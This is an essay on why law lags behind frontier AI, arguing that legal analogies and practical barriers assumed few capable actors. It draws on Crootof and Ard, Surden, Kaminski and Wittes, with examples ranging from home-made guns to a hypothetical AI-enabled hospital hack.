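# Why the law lags behind frontier AI: reasoning by analogy and the growing number of capable actors

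## The argument in brief and the legal terms it needs

The complaint that law cannot keep up with technology is much older than artificial intelligence. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has given the complaint a more particular form. General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, including ones its developer did not plan for, and some of those tasks used to need training that few people had. The worry is that a good deal of law depended on that fewness, though nobody wrote it down. Set out in full, the argument makes four claims:

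1. Lawyers and judges extend old rules to new technologies by analogy, comparing the new thing with something the rules already cover.
2. Many of those rules rest on an unstated assumption that few actors could do a given harmful act, because it took rare skill, money or materials.
3. General-purpose AI breaks that assumption by supplying the skill to many more actors.
4. Courts and legislatures are slow to notice the break and slow to repair the rules.

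The conclusion depends on all four. If AI adds little to what a determined person could already do, the old rules may still work even when lawyers reason about them clumsily. The problem is also temporary if courts and legislatures fix the rules promptly.

American gun law illustrates the argument without involving AI. In *Structuring Techlaw*, an article on how law and technology shape each other, Crootof and Ard (2021) observe that federal gun-control statutes regulate the sale and transfer of guns and largely leave alone people who make guns for personal use. People could always make a gun at home, but few did, because it took money and expertise and buying one was easier. Lawmakers therefore had little reason to regulate them. Then 3D printers let people make guns from a downloaded file. The statutes' wording had not changed, but many more people could now get a gun without a regulated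 sale.

Critics object to each of the four claims. Few doubt that lawyers argue by analogy, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* notes that some theorists deny this counts as reasoning at all. On the unstated assumption, Kolt argues in *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) that existing law developed to govern humans and human organisations, and Crootof and Ard hold that all laws rest on assumptions about the state of the world. It does not follow that any given rule rests on this particular assumption, which has to be shown rule by rule.

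The evidence about AI itself is stronger for computer crime than for biological weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. That is weaker evidence than a test showing that the models do help. On computer crime, the report cites AI companies' own security analyses, which indicate that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in their operations.

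People disagree most about the claim that the law is slow. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats the mismatch between paper-age legal processes and fast-moving AI systems as a failure of governance with real consequences. Crootof and Ard think the general complaint is simplistic. Someone who invents a new gadget must still obey commercial law when selling it, and commits a wrong by hitting someone with it. They say real lags exist but are exceptions. Legislatures have also been active. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts over 1,200 AI bills in American state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. The bills range from deepfakes to biased decision systems to rogue AI, so the count shows that lawmakers have noticed AI, but not whether they have noticed a change in who can do harm. Some slowness may also be prudent. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence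 dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed in the meantime.

### Where legal rules come from

American law has layers. The Constitution is at the top, then the statutes that Congress enacts, then the rules that federal agencies issue, and generally no layer may contradict one above it, as Davies explains in *An Introduction to the Structure and Sources of American Law*. States and cities have similar layers.

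A statute is a fixed text that a legislature has passed. An agency rule is usually more detailed, and it binds people because Congress gave the agency authority to make it. *How Laws Are Made* describes the usual procedure, in which the agency must invite public comment and consider it before finalizing the rule. An agency can therefore draw on expertise that a legislature lacks, but only within the powers the legislature has given it.

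Judges also make law. In the common-law systems of England and the United States, courts built whole fields of law, including most accident law, one dispute at a time. They also interpret statutes, and from then on the text and the court's reading of it are both binding, as Open Oregon's *Sources of Law* points out. Crootof and Ard add that American courts have more room to weigh consequences when applying judge-made law than when applying a statute. Courts are therefore likely to adapt negligence law to AI more readily than they would a criminal code.

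A precedent is a court's decision on a disputed point of law that later courts must treat as part of the law. Most cases create no precedent, because the parties disagree about the facts rather than the law. Under the doctrine of *stare decisis* ("standing by things decided"), a lower court must follow the courts above it even when it thinks they got the law wrong. Appeal courts usually follow their own past decisions too, but have a limited power to overrule them.

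The duty covers only cases that are the same in all relevant respects, and deciding what is relevant can be hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with the manufacturer. That ruling could cover only drinks, everything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless, and later judges have to work out which from the judgment as a whole. A judge may also *distinguish* a precedent, which means pointing to a difference in the new facts and making a narrower ruling that leaves the old result standing.

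Lawyers argue by analogy when no precedent covers the facts. If the law lets a person consent to a tattoo, a lawyer can argue that it should also let them consent to a decorative branding. A close analogy is a strong argument, but it never binds the court, and opposing lawyers will usually offer competing analogies. In some other legal systems, even a precedent has less force. Lawyers may cite earlier cases, but the court must justify its ruling from legislation or other legal materials.

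### Compensation, punishment and prevention

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured party can sue for compensation. The most familiar kind is negligence, which makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they are liable even if they took reasonable care. The claimant in a negligence case must also prove causation, which the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2019) splits into two requirements: the injury would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness, and the link between them is close enough for the law to recognize ("proximate" cause).

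Criminal law punishes harmful acts. The state brings the case, the penalty may be prison, and for serious offences the prosecutor must normally prove a guilty state of mind as well as the act. Regulation tries to prevent harm by requiring a licence, a test or a safeguard beforehand, or by banning the activity.

The division is rough. The Congressional Research Service lists deterrence and punishment among the purposes of tort law, alongside compensation, and the threat of prison is also meant to prevent harm. But tort law, criminal law and regulation depend on different things, so a rise in the number of people able to do harm strains each in a different way. A tort claim is worth little unless the victim can find a defendant with money. Criminal penalties deter only people who expect the police to catch them. A regulator can inspect a dozen laboratories but could hardly inspect a million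 homes. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that scholars of AI have given comparatively little attention to what happens after harm has occurred, including the question of who should pay.

### The terms for AI and the people around it

An AI model is a program that has learned from data how to produce its answers. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a given input. The developer builds the model, the deployer offers it in a service, and the user gives it a task. One company may fill all three roles, or they may be split among parties who don't know each other. For example, a shop can run a customer-service chatbot on another firm's model, and the customer may have heard of neither the model nor its maker. Bengio and colleagues use "developer" more widely, for any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI. The difference matters in law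 because the firm that adapts a model may be the one that introduces the fault. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a longer chain, from chip designers through cloud providers and data suppliers to the end user, and treat each stage as a place where a legislature could intervene.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The person who downloads it can be both its deployer and its user, with no company in between. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls, so it can watch for misuse or cut off a customer's access.

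An AI agent is a system that plans and takes many steps towards a goal without a person approving each step. It might write files, act on websites or hand part of the job to other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* presents the legal difficulty as tying each agent to an identifiable person or company that is responsible for what it does.

Far more people can use a frontier model than can build one. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, while at least 700 million people were using such systems every week by early 2026. The third claim is about the users. It concerns capable actors, meaning the people, groups, firms, states or AI agents able to carry out a given harmful act. Someone can become one without knowing how to train a model.

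### What it means for law to lag

People who say that law lags behind technology may have quite different complaints. Crootof and Ard sort these complaints by the kind of legal uncertainty involved, and their main example is a self-driving car on a road with a speed limit.

Lawmakers wrote the limit for human drivers, so it is unclear whether it applies to a driverless car. Crootof and Ard call this *application uncertainty*. It may be a gap, where perhaps no rule applies, or an overlap, where several rules apply and conflict.

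Even if the limit does apply, it may be unclear whether it should. This is *normative uncertainty*, which arises when a rule may no longer serve its aim because it covers too little or too much. If the limit exists because humans react too slowly at high speed, it may be pointless for a machine that reacts faster, but if it exists to save fuel or reduce pollution, it makes as much sense as ever.

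Someone must then decide, and *institutional uncertainty* is doubt about who should. A court can extend the speed limit to the new car, but it lacks a legislature's general power to make law. The legislature has that power but lacks an agency's expertise. The federal road-safety agency knows a great deal about roads, but not necessarily about robots.

Settling whether a rule applies can expose the doubt about its purpose. The law of war forbids attacks on civilian "objects", and Crootof and Ard cite a group of experts who had to decide whether a military operation against civilian data is such an attack. The experts reasoned that it is not, because an object is visible or tangible and data is neither. By this reasoning, an army may destroy a bank's record of everyone's accounts but not its local branch. Their reading of the word is defensible, but it leaves civilians badly protected.

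Much of the concern about frontier AI is of this second, normative sort. A statute against making biological weapons applies to a novice with a chatbot as clearly as to a trained microbiologist. But if attempts were rare mainly because the work was difficult, it is now doubtful whether the statute can keep them rare. Pointing out that the conduct is already illegal settles whether the statute applies but doesn't address this concern.

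In *No Machines in the Garden*, his 2021 Jotwell review of the article, Michael Madison judged the scheme a tool for understanding, not a method for deciding particular cases. He also noted that Crootof and Ard leave the full comparison of institutions to another paper. Their scheme therefore helps to state the claim that courts and legislatures are slow, but it cannot show that the claim is true.

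### New artifacts, new actors, new activities

Crootof and Ard trace these uncertainties to three sources. One is a new artifact, such as a health app whose data may or may not fall under medical privacy law. Another is a newly relevant actor. States developed most international law for themselves, and many of its obligations assume a state's capabilities, but corporations and armed groups can now raise money and use force on a comparable scale. The third is a new activity, such as hovering a drone above a neighbour's lawn day after day. Trespass law forbids landing the drone there but is less clear about hovering.

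Most debate about AI and law is about what a model is, such as whether it is a product or a service, whether its output is speech, or whether it could hold rights and duties of its own. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), which weighs fictional legal personhood against legal identity for AI, belongs to that debate. The four-claim argument is about who can now do a harmful thing and how many such actors there are, so it would stand even if everyone agreed on what a model is.

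Crootof and Ard would classify part of it differently. They speak of a change in activities when technology lowers a practical barrier (a cost, skill or scarcity that keeps people from an act without any law forbidding it) and a rare act becomes common. The home-made gun fits that description too. But counting acts leaves out facts about the people who commit them, such as whether a victim can find them and whether they have anything to lose, and much of the law depends on those facts.

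A rule can also become too broad as the number of actors grows. Congress designed the American copyright regime of 1976 for established companies and deliberate large-scale pirates, and its complexity and penalties were roughly suited to them. Home computers and digital distribution then made ordinary consumers subject to the same regime. They faced damages of up to $150,000, more than the median price of a house in many parts of the country.

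## How lawyers compare new technologies with old ones

In 1916 a federal court in Montana had to decide whether a car counted as a wagon. A statute made people forfeit a wagon if they used it to carry liquor into a prohibited area, and in this case someone had used a car. The case, which Crootof and Ard discuss, is simple enough to show each step of a legal analogy.

### From the old case to the new one

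*Analogical Reasoning* (Sunstein, 2021) describes in general terms how lawyers reason from one case to another. A lawyer starts with a case whose outcome is settled. Here, the owner of a wagon full of liquor would lose the wagon. The lawyer then compares the wagon with the car in the new case. Both carry liquor and run on wheels, but the car has an engine instead of a horse. Next, the lawyer looks for a principle that explains why the owner would lose the wagon. If that principle also covers cars, the owner loses the car.

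Sunstein considers finding the principle the crucial step and the most difficult. If the statute existed to punish people for bringing liquor into the area, whether a vehicle has an engine makes no difference. But a judge who thinks people should lose their property only under a plainly worded statute will read "wagon" literally. The Montana court decided that the statute did not cover automobiles.

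Crootof and Ard use the term *legally salient characteristic* for a feature that matters to a rule's purpose. Having four wheels may be salient under a statute on axle standards but irrelevant under one on speed limits, so no list of features can define a car for every legal purpose. Their harder example is an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets independently. Lawyers can compare it with other weapons when deciding how an army may use it. Child soldiers and animals in combat are closer comparisons for deciding who is responsible for its mistakes, because they also act independently and the threat of punishment does not deter them. But international criminal law cannot hold a child or an animal individually liable, so the closer comparison reveals a gap in the law.

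A court can also distinguish the earlier case. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a court has ruled that anyone who receives trust property as a wrongful gift must return it. If a later recipient has already used such property as security for a loan, the court may treat the loan as a relevant difference and let this person keep the property. The Berkman Klein Center's *Legal Reasoning* describes lawyers as comparing a new case both with cases that fell under a rule and with cases that did not.

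The wording of the question also affects the answer. Lawyers often ask whether Uber is a taxi service or a data company, and Crootof and Ard point out that this wording assumes it can't be both. If lawyers ask instead whether any existing category fits, the natural conclusion is that the legislature must write a new law. Both questions can be reasonable, and lawyers tend to ask the one that suits their client.

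Some theorists deny that analogy is a form of reasoning at all, and Alexander (1996), in *Bad beginnings*, called it "a fantasy". Alexander, Judge Richard Posner and the philosopher Ronald Dworkin all objected that nobody can identify an earlier case as similar without already having a view of which similarities count, so the comparison seems to add nothing. Schauer and Spellman (2017), in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, reply that lawyers begin by perceiving a similarity, and that training and experience shape what they perceive. This is plausible for familiar kinds of dispute but less reassuring for new technology, because lawyers train on old cases and cannot learn from them what will matter about a machine that did not yet exist.

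### Why lawyers value the method

Judges who disagree about principles can often agree about cases. Sunstein made this point in a 1993 article, which Lakier quotes with approval in *The Problem Isn't the Use of Analogies but the Analogies Courts Use* (2018). One judge may think the American constitution protects speech for the sake of democracy and another may think it does so for individual autonomy, but they can still agree that a magazine deserves the same protection as a novel.

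Lakier's example is *Winters v. New York* (1948). New York had convicted a bookdealer under a law against distributing magazines full of lurid true-crime stories. The state courts upheld the conviction because they saw very little social value in the magazines. The Supreme Court reversed it because the magazines resembled, in the respects that mattered, literature the First Amendment already protected. Lakier argues that judges who have to reason by comparison find it harder to favour speakers they like.

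Extending an old rule also takes less effort than writing a new one. This matters most in international law, where amending a treaty means renegotiating it among many states. Maas, in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, suggests that many states would therefore rather fit cyberwar into existing norms than negotiate new ones.

Crootof and Ard note that lawyers can apply a rule by analogy without agreeing on its purpose. This is convenient, but it also lets them apply the rule without examining the assumptions behind it, including assumptions about how many people could do the harm.

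### How comparisons go wrong

In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), lawyers and judges drew three different analogies for the same service. Aereo rented small antennas to its subscribers, who used them to record television broadcasts and send them to their own devices over the internet. The Supreme Court had to decide whether this infringed the broadcasters' copyright. Aereo's lawyers compared the service to a home antenna and a video recorder, which earlier cases had allowed. The majority compared it to cable television and ruled against the company. The dissenting justices compared it to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card.

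Each comparison was accurate in some respect. The home antenna comparison reflected the viewer's choice of what to watch and when, but left out the company that was making money from other people's programmes. The cable television comparison accounted for the company's role but played down the viewer's. Under the copy shop comparison, any wrongful copying would be the customer's doing. A judge could not choose among them by examining the antennas more closely, because the choice depended on which of these facts ought to matter in copyright law.

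The London Naval Treaty of 1930 and the London Protocol of 1936 held submarines to the same rule as surface warships. Neither could put an enemy merchant ship out of action without first making sure that its passengers and crew were safe. A surface warship could take people aboard or escort the ship to port. A submarine was too small to carry the passengers, and it exposed itself to attack if it surfaced to escort the ship. It could therefore hardly obey the rule and still operate as a submarine, which suggests that the comparison with surface warships was a bad one. Navies widely ignored the rule in the Second World War, but this is weaker evidence because states at war break rules for many reasons.

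An analogy can also work well at first and then be stretched too far. *Trespass to chattels* is an old tort that protects movable property from interference. American courts applied it to spam, treating unwanted email as interference with someone's computer, and then to non-commercial email and useful web crawlers, which are programs that visit web pages automatically, for example to index them for a search engine. People connect servers to the public internet so that strangers can send them requests, an important difference from furniture that the analogy leaves out.

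Bad comparisons are hard to get rid of once a rule is based on them. People who dislike the rule may still value knowing what it is, and inventors design their products around it. For example, whether regulators class a cryptocurrency as a currency, a security or a commodity will affect which kinds of cryptocurrency people build. The Stanford Encyclopedia also notes that an appeal court generally will not overrule its own earlier decision just because it believes the decision was wrong, and may require the error to be plain. The submarine treaties technically still bind the states that signed them.

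The idea of the internet as a place shows that an early choice of analogy can have far-reaching effects. American disability law requires access to "places" of public accommodation, and campaigners used the idea to argue that the law covered web "sites". They made many websites more accessible, but Crootof and Ard report the criticism that focusing on websites drew attention away from the rest of the internet's infrastructure. People who wanted governments to stay out of the internet altogether had earlier used the same idea. In 1996 the writer John Perry Barlow declared cyberspace a realm where governments had no sovereignty. Critics have since argued that thinking of cyberspace as a place made it easier to impose property rules on what had been held in common.

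Crootof and Ard worry most about technologies that people are still learning how to use, because the first analogy may determine the rules for a technology before anyone knows what it is for. General-purpose AI is an unusually good example of such a technology.

### The comparisons people make for AI

Maas collected 55 analogies for AI from experts, policymakers and public debate, and sorted them by what they describe. The table gives one example of each kind.

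| What the analogy describes | Example | What it brings to policymakers' attention |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | An ordinary IT product | Product safety rules and procurement |
| How AI works | A base on which others build (a "foundation model") | Flaws that carry over into later models; the developer's liability |
| How people relate to AI | An animal | Who is responsible for its actions; protection from abuse |
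| What people use AI for | A weapon | Proliferation, traceability and terrorism |
| What side effects AI has | A pollutant of public information | The reliability of what people read online |

Some of the analogies conflict. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* contrasts the "black box", which implies that nobody can understand how an AI system works, with the "organism", which implies that scientists can study and explain it.

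The collection shows which comparisons are in circulation, but not how much influence they have. Maas cites one experiment on their influence, a 2011 study of attitudes to crime. Participants who read about crime as a "beast" favoured policing and punishment, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. Still, a majority of the "virus" group preferred policing and punishment. The participants were also not judges with a precedent to follow.

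The comparison a court accepts can decide a case. Section 230, part of a 1996 federal statute, protects online services from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's developer may share that protection if a court treats the chatbot as a kind of search engine, but may be liable for its output if the court sees it as creating its own content. Artists suing the makers of image generators have called them collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Defenders of the technology compare the models to an art inspector who measures every picture without keeping any of them.

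Boine (2026), in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, claims a larger effect, on national policy. In 2016 and 2017 a program from Google's DeepMind beat the world's best players of the board game Go, and in July 2017 China published a plan to lead the world in AI. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called the Go matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that spurred the American space programme. American writers and officials took up the comparison, and talk of a new Cold War followed. Boine argues that this talk made export controls seem natural and cooperation seem naive, although the Chinese plan never mentioned the United States. The sequence of events gives the argument some support, but American officials also had a reason unrelated to Sputnik: most advanced chips came from one company in Taiwan. It is hard to tell how much the policy would have differed under another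 metaphor.

Proposals for regulating AI tend to borrow from a few familiar fields. Goodman, in *Regulatory Analogies, LLMs, and Generative AI*, examines comparisons with nuclear weapons, pharmaceuticals, consumer products and pollution, and concludes that lawmakers will have to draw on many precedents without committing to one. Each of the four comparisons fits part of the problem.

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology focus on the risk of catastrophe. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that leading researchers ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and that UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because they can look for scarce materials and large plants. Building a frontier model also requires rare and expensive equipment, but people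 can copy a finished model by downloading it.

People who prefer to compare AI to drugs want developers to prove safety before release. Since 1938, American drug companies have had to show that a new drug is safe before selling it, and since 1962 they have also had to provide substantial evidence that it works for its intended use. General-purpose AI has no single intended use, so a developer could pass every test and still not know how the model will behave in uses that weren't tested.

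Consumer-product law offers an established way to deal with dangerous goods, but it usually protects the people who bought or used them, and the victim of a cyberattack may never have used the model. Maas adds that product rules may miss harms to fundamental rights and risks that arise during a system's development. Pollution law is better suited to damage that many parties cause together and that victims can't trace to any one of them. But polluters rarely intend the harm they cause, unlike someone who uses AI to attack a hospital.

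*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* argues that people who choose an analogy for AI also take a side on who should control it. Comparing AI with nuclear weapons favours a small group of experts with security clearances, and comparing it with electricity favours builders and investors. A lawmaker who adopts one of these comparisons may therefore choose a regulator without discussing the choice.

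Even comparing one kind of AI with another can mislead. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that policymakers designed many regulatory tools for predictive systems, such as those that score people or sort applications. It argues that some of the assumptions behind those tools fail for systems that generate text or images, partly because generative systems are so general and adaptable. Boine finds a similar problem in the EU's AI Act, which she says combines several incompatible ideas of what AI is.

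### One model and four comparisons

Suppose a company releases an open-weight model that is good at finding flaws in software. A man with little technical skill downloads it, runs it at home, and uses it to break into a hospital's network and destroy its records. He has clearly committed a crime. It is harder to say what the company, or anyone else who helped the model reach him, should have done.

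The company's lawyers might compare the model to a book and say that the company published information. American courts have generally held that publishers have no duty to check whether a book's contents are safe to follow, although a publisher who intends to help criminals can lose that protection. On this comparison, the company owes the hospital almost nothing, and responsibility stays with the attacker. That is tolerable for books because even if a million people read a dangerous manual, very few will have the skill, equipment and patience to carry out what it describes. The model can supply much of the skill by writing the attack program and correcting it when it fails.

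The hospital's lawyers might reply that the model is like a gun, a dangerous tool that the company distributed. American gun law puts its main preventive duty on the seller. A licensed dealer must check the buyer's background and keep a record of the sale. The manufacturer owes victims much less, since a 2005 federal statute bars most lawsuits over the criminal misuse of guns. By this analogy, the website that hosts the model would have to check who is downloading it. Gun law is designed for many potential wrongdoers, because firing a gun takes little training. But it depends on them acquiring guns one at a time, mostly from a seller whom the state can license, whereas anyone who has the model's weights can pass on perfect copies without a seller.

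The gun comparison also raises a constitutional issue that a hospital's lawyers may not welcome, since Americans have a right to bear arms. Schauer and Spellman's *Guns, Analogies, and Constitutional Interpretation Across Centuries* discusses how hard it is for courts to apply an amendment from 1791 to weapons that did not exist then. Calling software a weapon would add to that difficulty.

An AI model can be compared to a chemical precursor, a common chemical that is also an ingredient of explosives. EU law keeps the most dangerous precursors from the general public, with limited exceptions, and requires sellers to report suspicious transactions. Businesses along the supply chain must therefore know what they are selling and notice odd customers. The system depends on wrongdoers being few among the many farmers, cleaners and laboratories that buy these chemicals, and on unusual purchases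 standing out. It also helps that the buyer still has to know some chemistry. Downloading a model does not stand out, because an attacker and a student of computer security download the same file. The comparison suits a closed model better, since its developer can look for suspicious requests.

The company could also say that it supplied ordinary software. Software suppliers mostly set out their duties in contracts, and their licences usually disclaim liability for most losses. The hospital has no contract with the company anyway. Firms lawfully sell tools for breaking into networks because defenders use them to test their own systems, and computer-crime law deals with the people who misuse them. This arrangement works best when there are few enough intruders for the police to pursue individually. Ready-made attack programs had increased the number of intruders long before frontier AI, so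 the model would make an existing problem worse.

Some AI researchers have relied on the software comparison to argue for publishing their work openly. Security researchers often disclose the flaws they find so that the supplier can fix them, and these AI researchers argue that openness about AI will help defenders in the same way. Crootof and Ard object that this overlooks how much easier it is to patch software than to fix the weaknesses that AI might exploit. For the hospital, the comparison is closer than usual because the flaw is in software and someone can patch it, although nobody can patch the attacker's copy of the model. But the patch may come too late, since an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw and a hospital may be running old equipment that it cannot quickly update.

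A lawyer could use the facts to defend any of the four comparisons. They lead to different duties, from almost none to checking every customer, and place them on different people. They also imply different expectations about how many people will try to do harm and how many will succeed, but those expectations are never stated in the argument about whether a model is more like a book or a gun.

### When several bodies of law apply at once

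Goodman's advice to borrow from many precedents seems to avoid the need to choose among the four, but it has its own danger. *AI and Doctrinal Collapse* (Solow-Niederman, 2026) describes that danger for AI training data, which copyright law and privacy law both govern for different reasons. The paper uses the term "inter-regime doctrinal collapse" for cases where two bodies of law cover the same thing, the boundary between them blurs, and their underlying purposes cannot be reconciled.

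The main example is OpenAI, which has argued that its training data was public, and so free of copyright and privacy restrictions, but has also refused to disclose the data on the ground that it is confidential. In a copyright suit brought by the *New York Times* and others, the newspapers wanted OpenAI to preserve records of what its chatbot had produced for users. OpenAI objected that this would harm users' privacy. Solow-Niederman points out that a company can make this objection even if it violated other people's privacy when it gathered the training data. The objection may still be sound, but a company with good lawyers can rely on whichever of two sets of rules suits it at the time.

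Solow-Niederman distinguishes this overlap from a legal gap, since the difficulty comes from too much law, and denies that speed is the fundamental cause. In this account, AI strains privacy law where it was already weak, such as in its reliance on people reading and accepting privacy policies. A faster legislature could therefore leave the same overlap in place, which counts against the simplest complaint about lag. Overlap is not always harmful. The Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer-protection agency, built much of its digital privacy work by combining privacy law with consumer law.

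A developer could use the same tactic with dangerous capabilities, which the article does not cover. The developer might describe its model as speech when a victim sues and as a commercial product when it enforces its licence terms. It is uncertain whether courts would accept both descriptions, but they would be more likely to if different judges heard the cases and each considered only one comparison.

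### Whether the fault lies in analogy itself

The technology scholar Heather Whitney thinks courts should rely less on analogies and, where possible, reason directly from the values that free speech serves. Judges in free-speech cases have often compared search engines to newspapers. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which published Whitney's paper, asks why they should not compare Google and Facebook to a shopping mall or a company town instead.

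Lakier agrees that the newspaper comparison is poor but disagrees about what should replace it. In *Zhang v. Baidu.com* (2014), the owners of pro-democracy websites sued the Chinese search company Baidu for leaving them out of its results. The court dismissed the suit because it treated Baidu's choice like an editor's choice of articles. Lakier argues that the court overlooked that a newspaper is legally responsible for the articles it prints and that readers associate them with its views. Neither is true of a search engine and the sites it lists. Lakier thinks a cable television company is a closer match, because it too gives people access to material that others have made. Courts have let the government regulate cable companies more than newspapers, so this comparison would have left more room for the plaintiffs' claim. The cable comparison is also imperfect, because cable networks cost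 so much to build that cable companies often have a degree of monopoly power that search engines lack.

Crootof and Ard take the same side. They want anyone who uses an analogy to consider alternatives, admit its limits and check regularly whether it still fits. This is good advice, and it answers the charge that analogy must mislead, but it is less clear who will follow it. Crootof and Ard say that lawyers have an incentive to promote misleading comparisons that help them win, and it is a separate question whether judges can correct the results in time.

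A careful lawyer could take the number of capable actors into account. Crootof and Ard include the actors whom a technology empowers among the things that may be legally salient. But the lawyer first has to know that the old rule depended on that number being small. Courts and legislatures seldom recorded that dependence, because they had no reason to think about it while the harmful act remained difficult.

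## How difficulty has served as an unwritten limit on harm

American court files often contain social security numbers, bank details and other facts people would prefer to keep private, yet most of the files are public. Until courts put them online, a stranger who wanted those details had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the file and search through what might be thousands of pages, so few people did. *Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) argues that the effort required protected people's privacy much as a law would have, although no legislature had passed one.

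### Surden's theory of practical barriers

Surden starts from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's idea that law is only one of several things that restrain people, along with prices, social norms, and the physical and technical state of the world. Surden calls the last of these "structure". Each restraint works by making some conduct harder or less attractive.

Some structural barriers are deliberate, such as a fence or the encryption on a computer file. Others are by-products, such as the bulk of court files, which nobody intended as a privacy protection. Surden calls these by-products "latent structural constraints", and they are the practical barriers of the four-claim argument. Another example, in 2007, was the cost of secretly sequencing someone's DNA to find out which diseases they might get, which was so high that lawmakers could leave the practice unregulated.

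Surden compares these barriers to legal rights. The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld defined one kind of right by the duty it puts on other people, so a landowner's right to exclude strangers is their duty to stay out. If the difficulty or expense of entering keeps strangers out just as reliably, the landowner has something very like a right, though no law provides it. Surden concludes that lawmakers should consider whether to turn such a protection into law before it disappears, but not that every such protection should become law.

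Practical barriers to harm are hard to notice. Anyone can look up a statute, but no one keeps a list of what people don't do because it is too much trouble. While a barrier works, few people are harmed, so few complain that the law doesn't prohibit the conduct. The lack of a law may therefore mean that lawmakers decided the conduct was harmless, or that they never thought about it.

A practical barrier can be stronger than a law while it lasts. Surden compares a speed limit with a car whose computer will not let it exceed 100 miles per hour. The speed limit deters drivers only through the expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught and convicted multiplied by the size of the punishment, whereas the computer prevents the speeding. But a practical barrier depends entirely on the conduct being difficult, so it can fail abruptly when a new technology makes the conduct easy. For the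 people it protected, the effect is the same as if a law had been repealed, but without a vote by the legislature.

Photocopiers, home computers and the internet removed a practical limit on copyright infringement by making copying easy. Publishers responded with digital locks, which Surden describes as a deliberate attempt to make copying difficult again.

Restoring all of the lost difficulty would usually be a mistake, because difficulty prevents useful conduct as well as harmful conduct. The high cost of sequencing DNA, for example, held back doctors as well as people who wanted to pry into others' genetic information. Surden therefore suggests asking which difficulty a technology reduces, what unwanted conduct that difficulty was preventing, and how else society could prevent that conduct while allowing the rest.

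### The scene a law takes for granted

Kaminski (2021), in *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene*, describes the same problem from the lawmaker's side. The legal scholars Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel use the term "imagined regulatory scene" for the typical people, places and acts that someone has in mind when making or applying a law. For the American rule against censoring speech because of its content, the scene is a government silencing communists or anti-war protesters. Kaminski focuses on cases where the scene stays recognisable but a technology changes what the people in it can do.

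The main example is photography. In 1890 the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis called for a legal right to privacy because they worried about instant cameras and gossip newspapers. Before those existed, anyone who wanted to circulate a picture of a private moment had to draw it from memory, and there was little market for the drawing. Neighbours could also shun a gossip. Warren and Brandeis argued that the law now had to protect privacy as these obstacles had.

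People had learned to live with ordinary cameras partly because they could see the photographer, object, or put up a fence. A drone can fly over the fence while its operator stands too far away to be shamed into stopping. The law of photography may not have changed, but people have lost some of their ability to protect themselves. Surden concentrates on how difficult an act is for the wrongdoer, and Kaminski's account adds what the victim could do about it.

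Kaminski also reports the objection that this way of thinking is conservative and imagines a past in which policy was perfectly balanced. People also disagree about what the balance was. Orin Kerr, who thinks judges should restore the old level of police power when technology upsets it, assumes that the police were always free to watch people in public. Laura Donohue emphasises that they could not cheaply follow many people at once. Anyone who identifies a lost barrier still has to argue that the law should replace it.

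### From privacy to violence

That argument is easier to make for violence than for privacy, since nobody doubts that lawmakers want to prevent mass murder. The cases also differ because killing, poisoning and sabotage have long been crimes, while the stranger reading court files broke no law. Surden's theory allows for a law and a practical barrier working side by side. When the barrier fails, the law remains, but it gives weaker protection alone because people can choose to break it.

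The most destructive weapons were so hard to acquire that lawmakers thought mainly about governments. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point observes that states dominated technological innovation in the twentieth century, and that military or scientific elites limited who could get new technologies. Wittes (2010), in *Innovation's Darker Future*, notes that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 dealt almost entirely with state weapons programmes, because the idea that anyone else could develop or use such weapons on a significant scale seemed like science fiction.

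The Biological Weapons Convention required each state to stop people from making biological weapons on its territory, so its drafters gave some thought to private individuals. But the United States ratified the convention in 1975 and did not apply its restrictions to private individuals until 1989. Before then, in 1984, followers of a religious cult caused an outbreak of salmonella in Oregon, and investigators took a year to realise that it was an attack.

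Congress went further after someone mailed anthrax to American offices in 2001, killing five people. It criminalized possessing a biological agent without a peaceful purpose and required people who handled the most dangerous agents to register and pass a background check. By 2009 the FBI had completed 32,742 checks and barred 208 people. In Surden's terms, Congress replaced a practical barrier with a legal one after the practical barrier had failed. Wittes thought the law was well designed but would do little more than inconvenience a determined attacker.

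In *The Future of Violence*, Wittes and Blum (2015) extended the argument to networked computers and robotics. They called these, together with biotechnology, "technologies of mass empowerment", because they give many individuals a power to harm that used to belong to states. This creates "many-to-many" threats and defences, in which anyone can attack anyone from anywhere. Wittes and Blum thought this endangered a basic premise of the liberal state, that people give up some liberty to a government because it can protect them.

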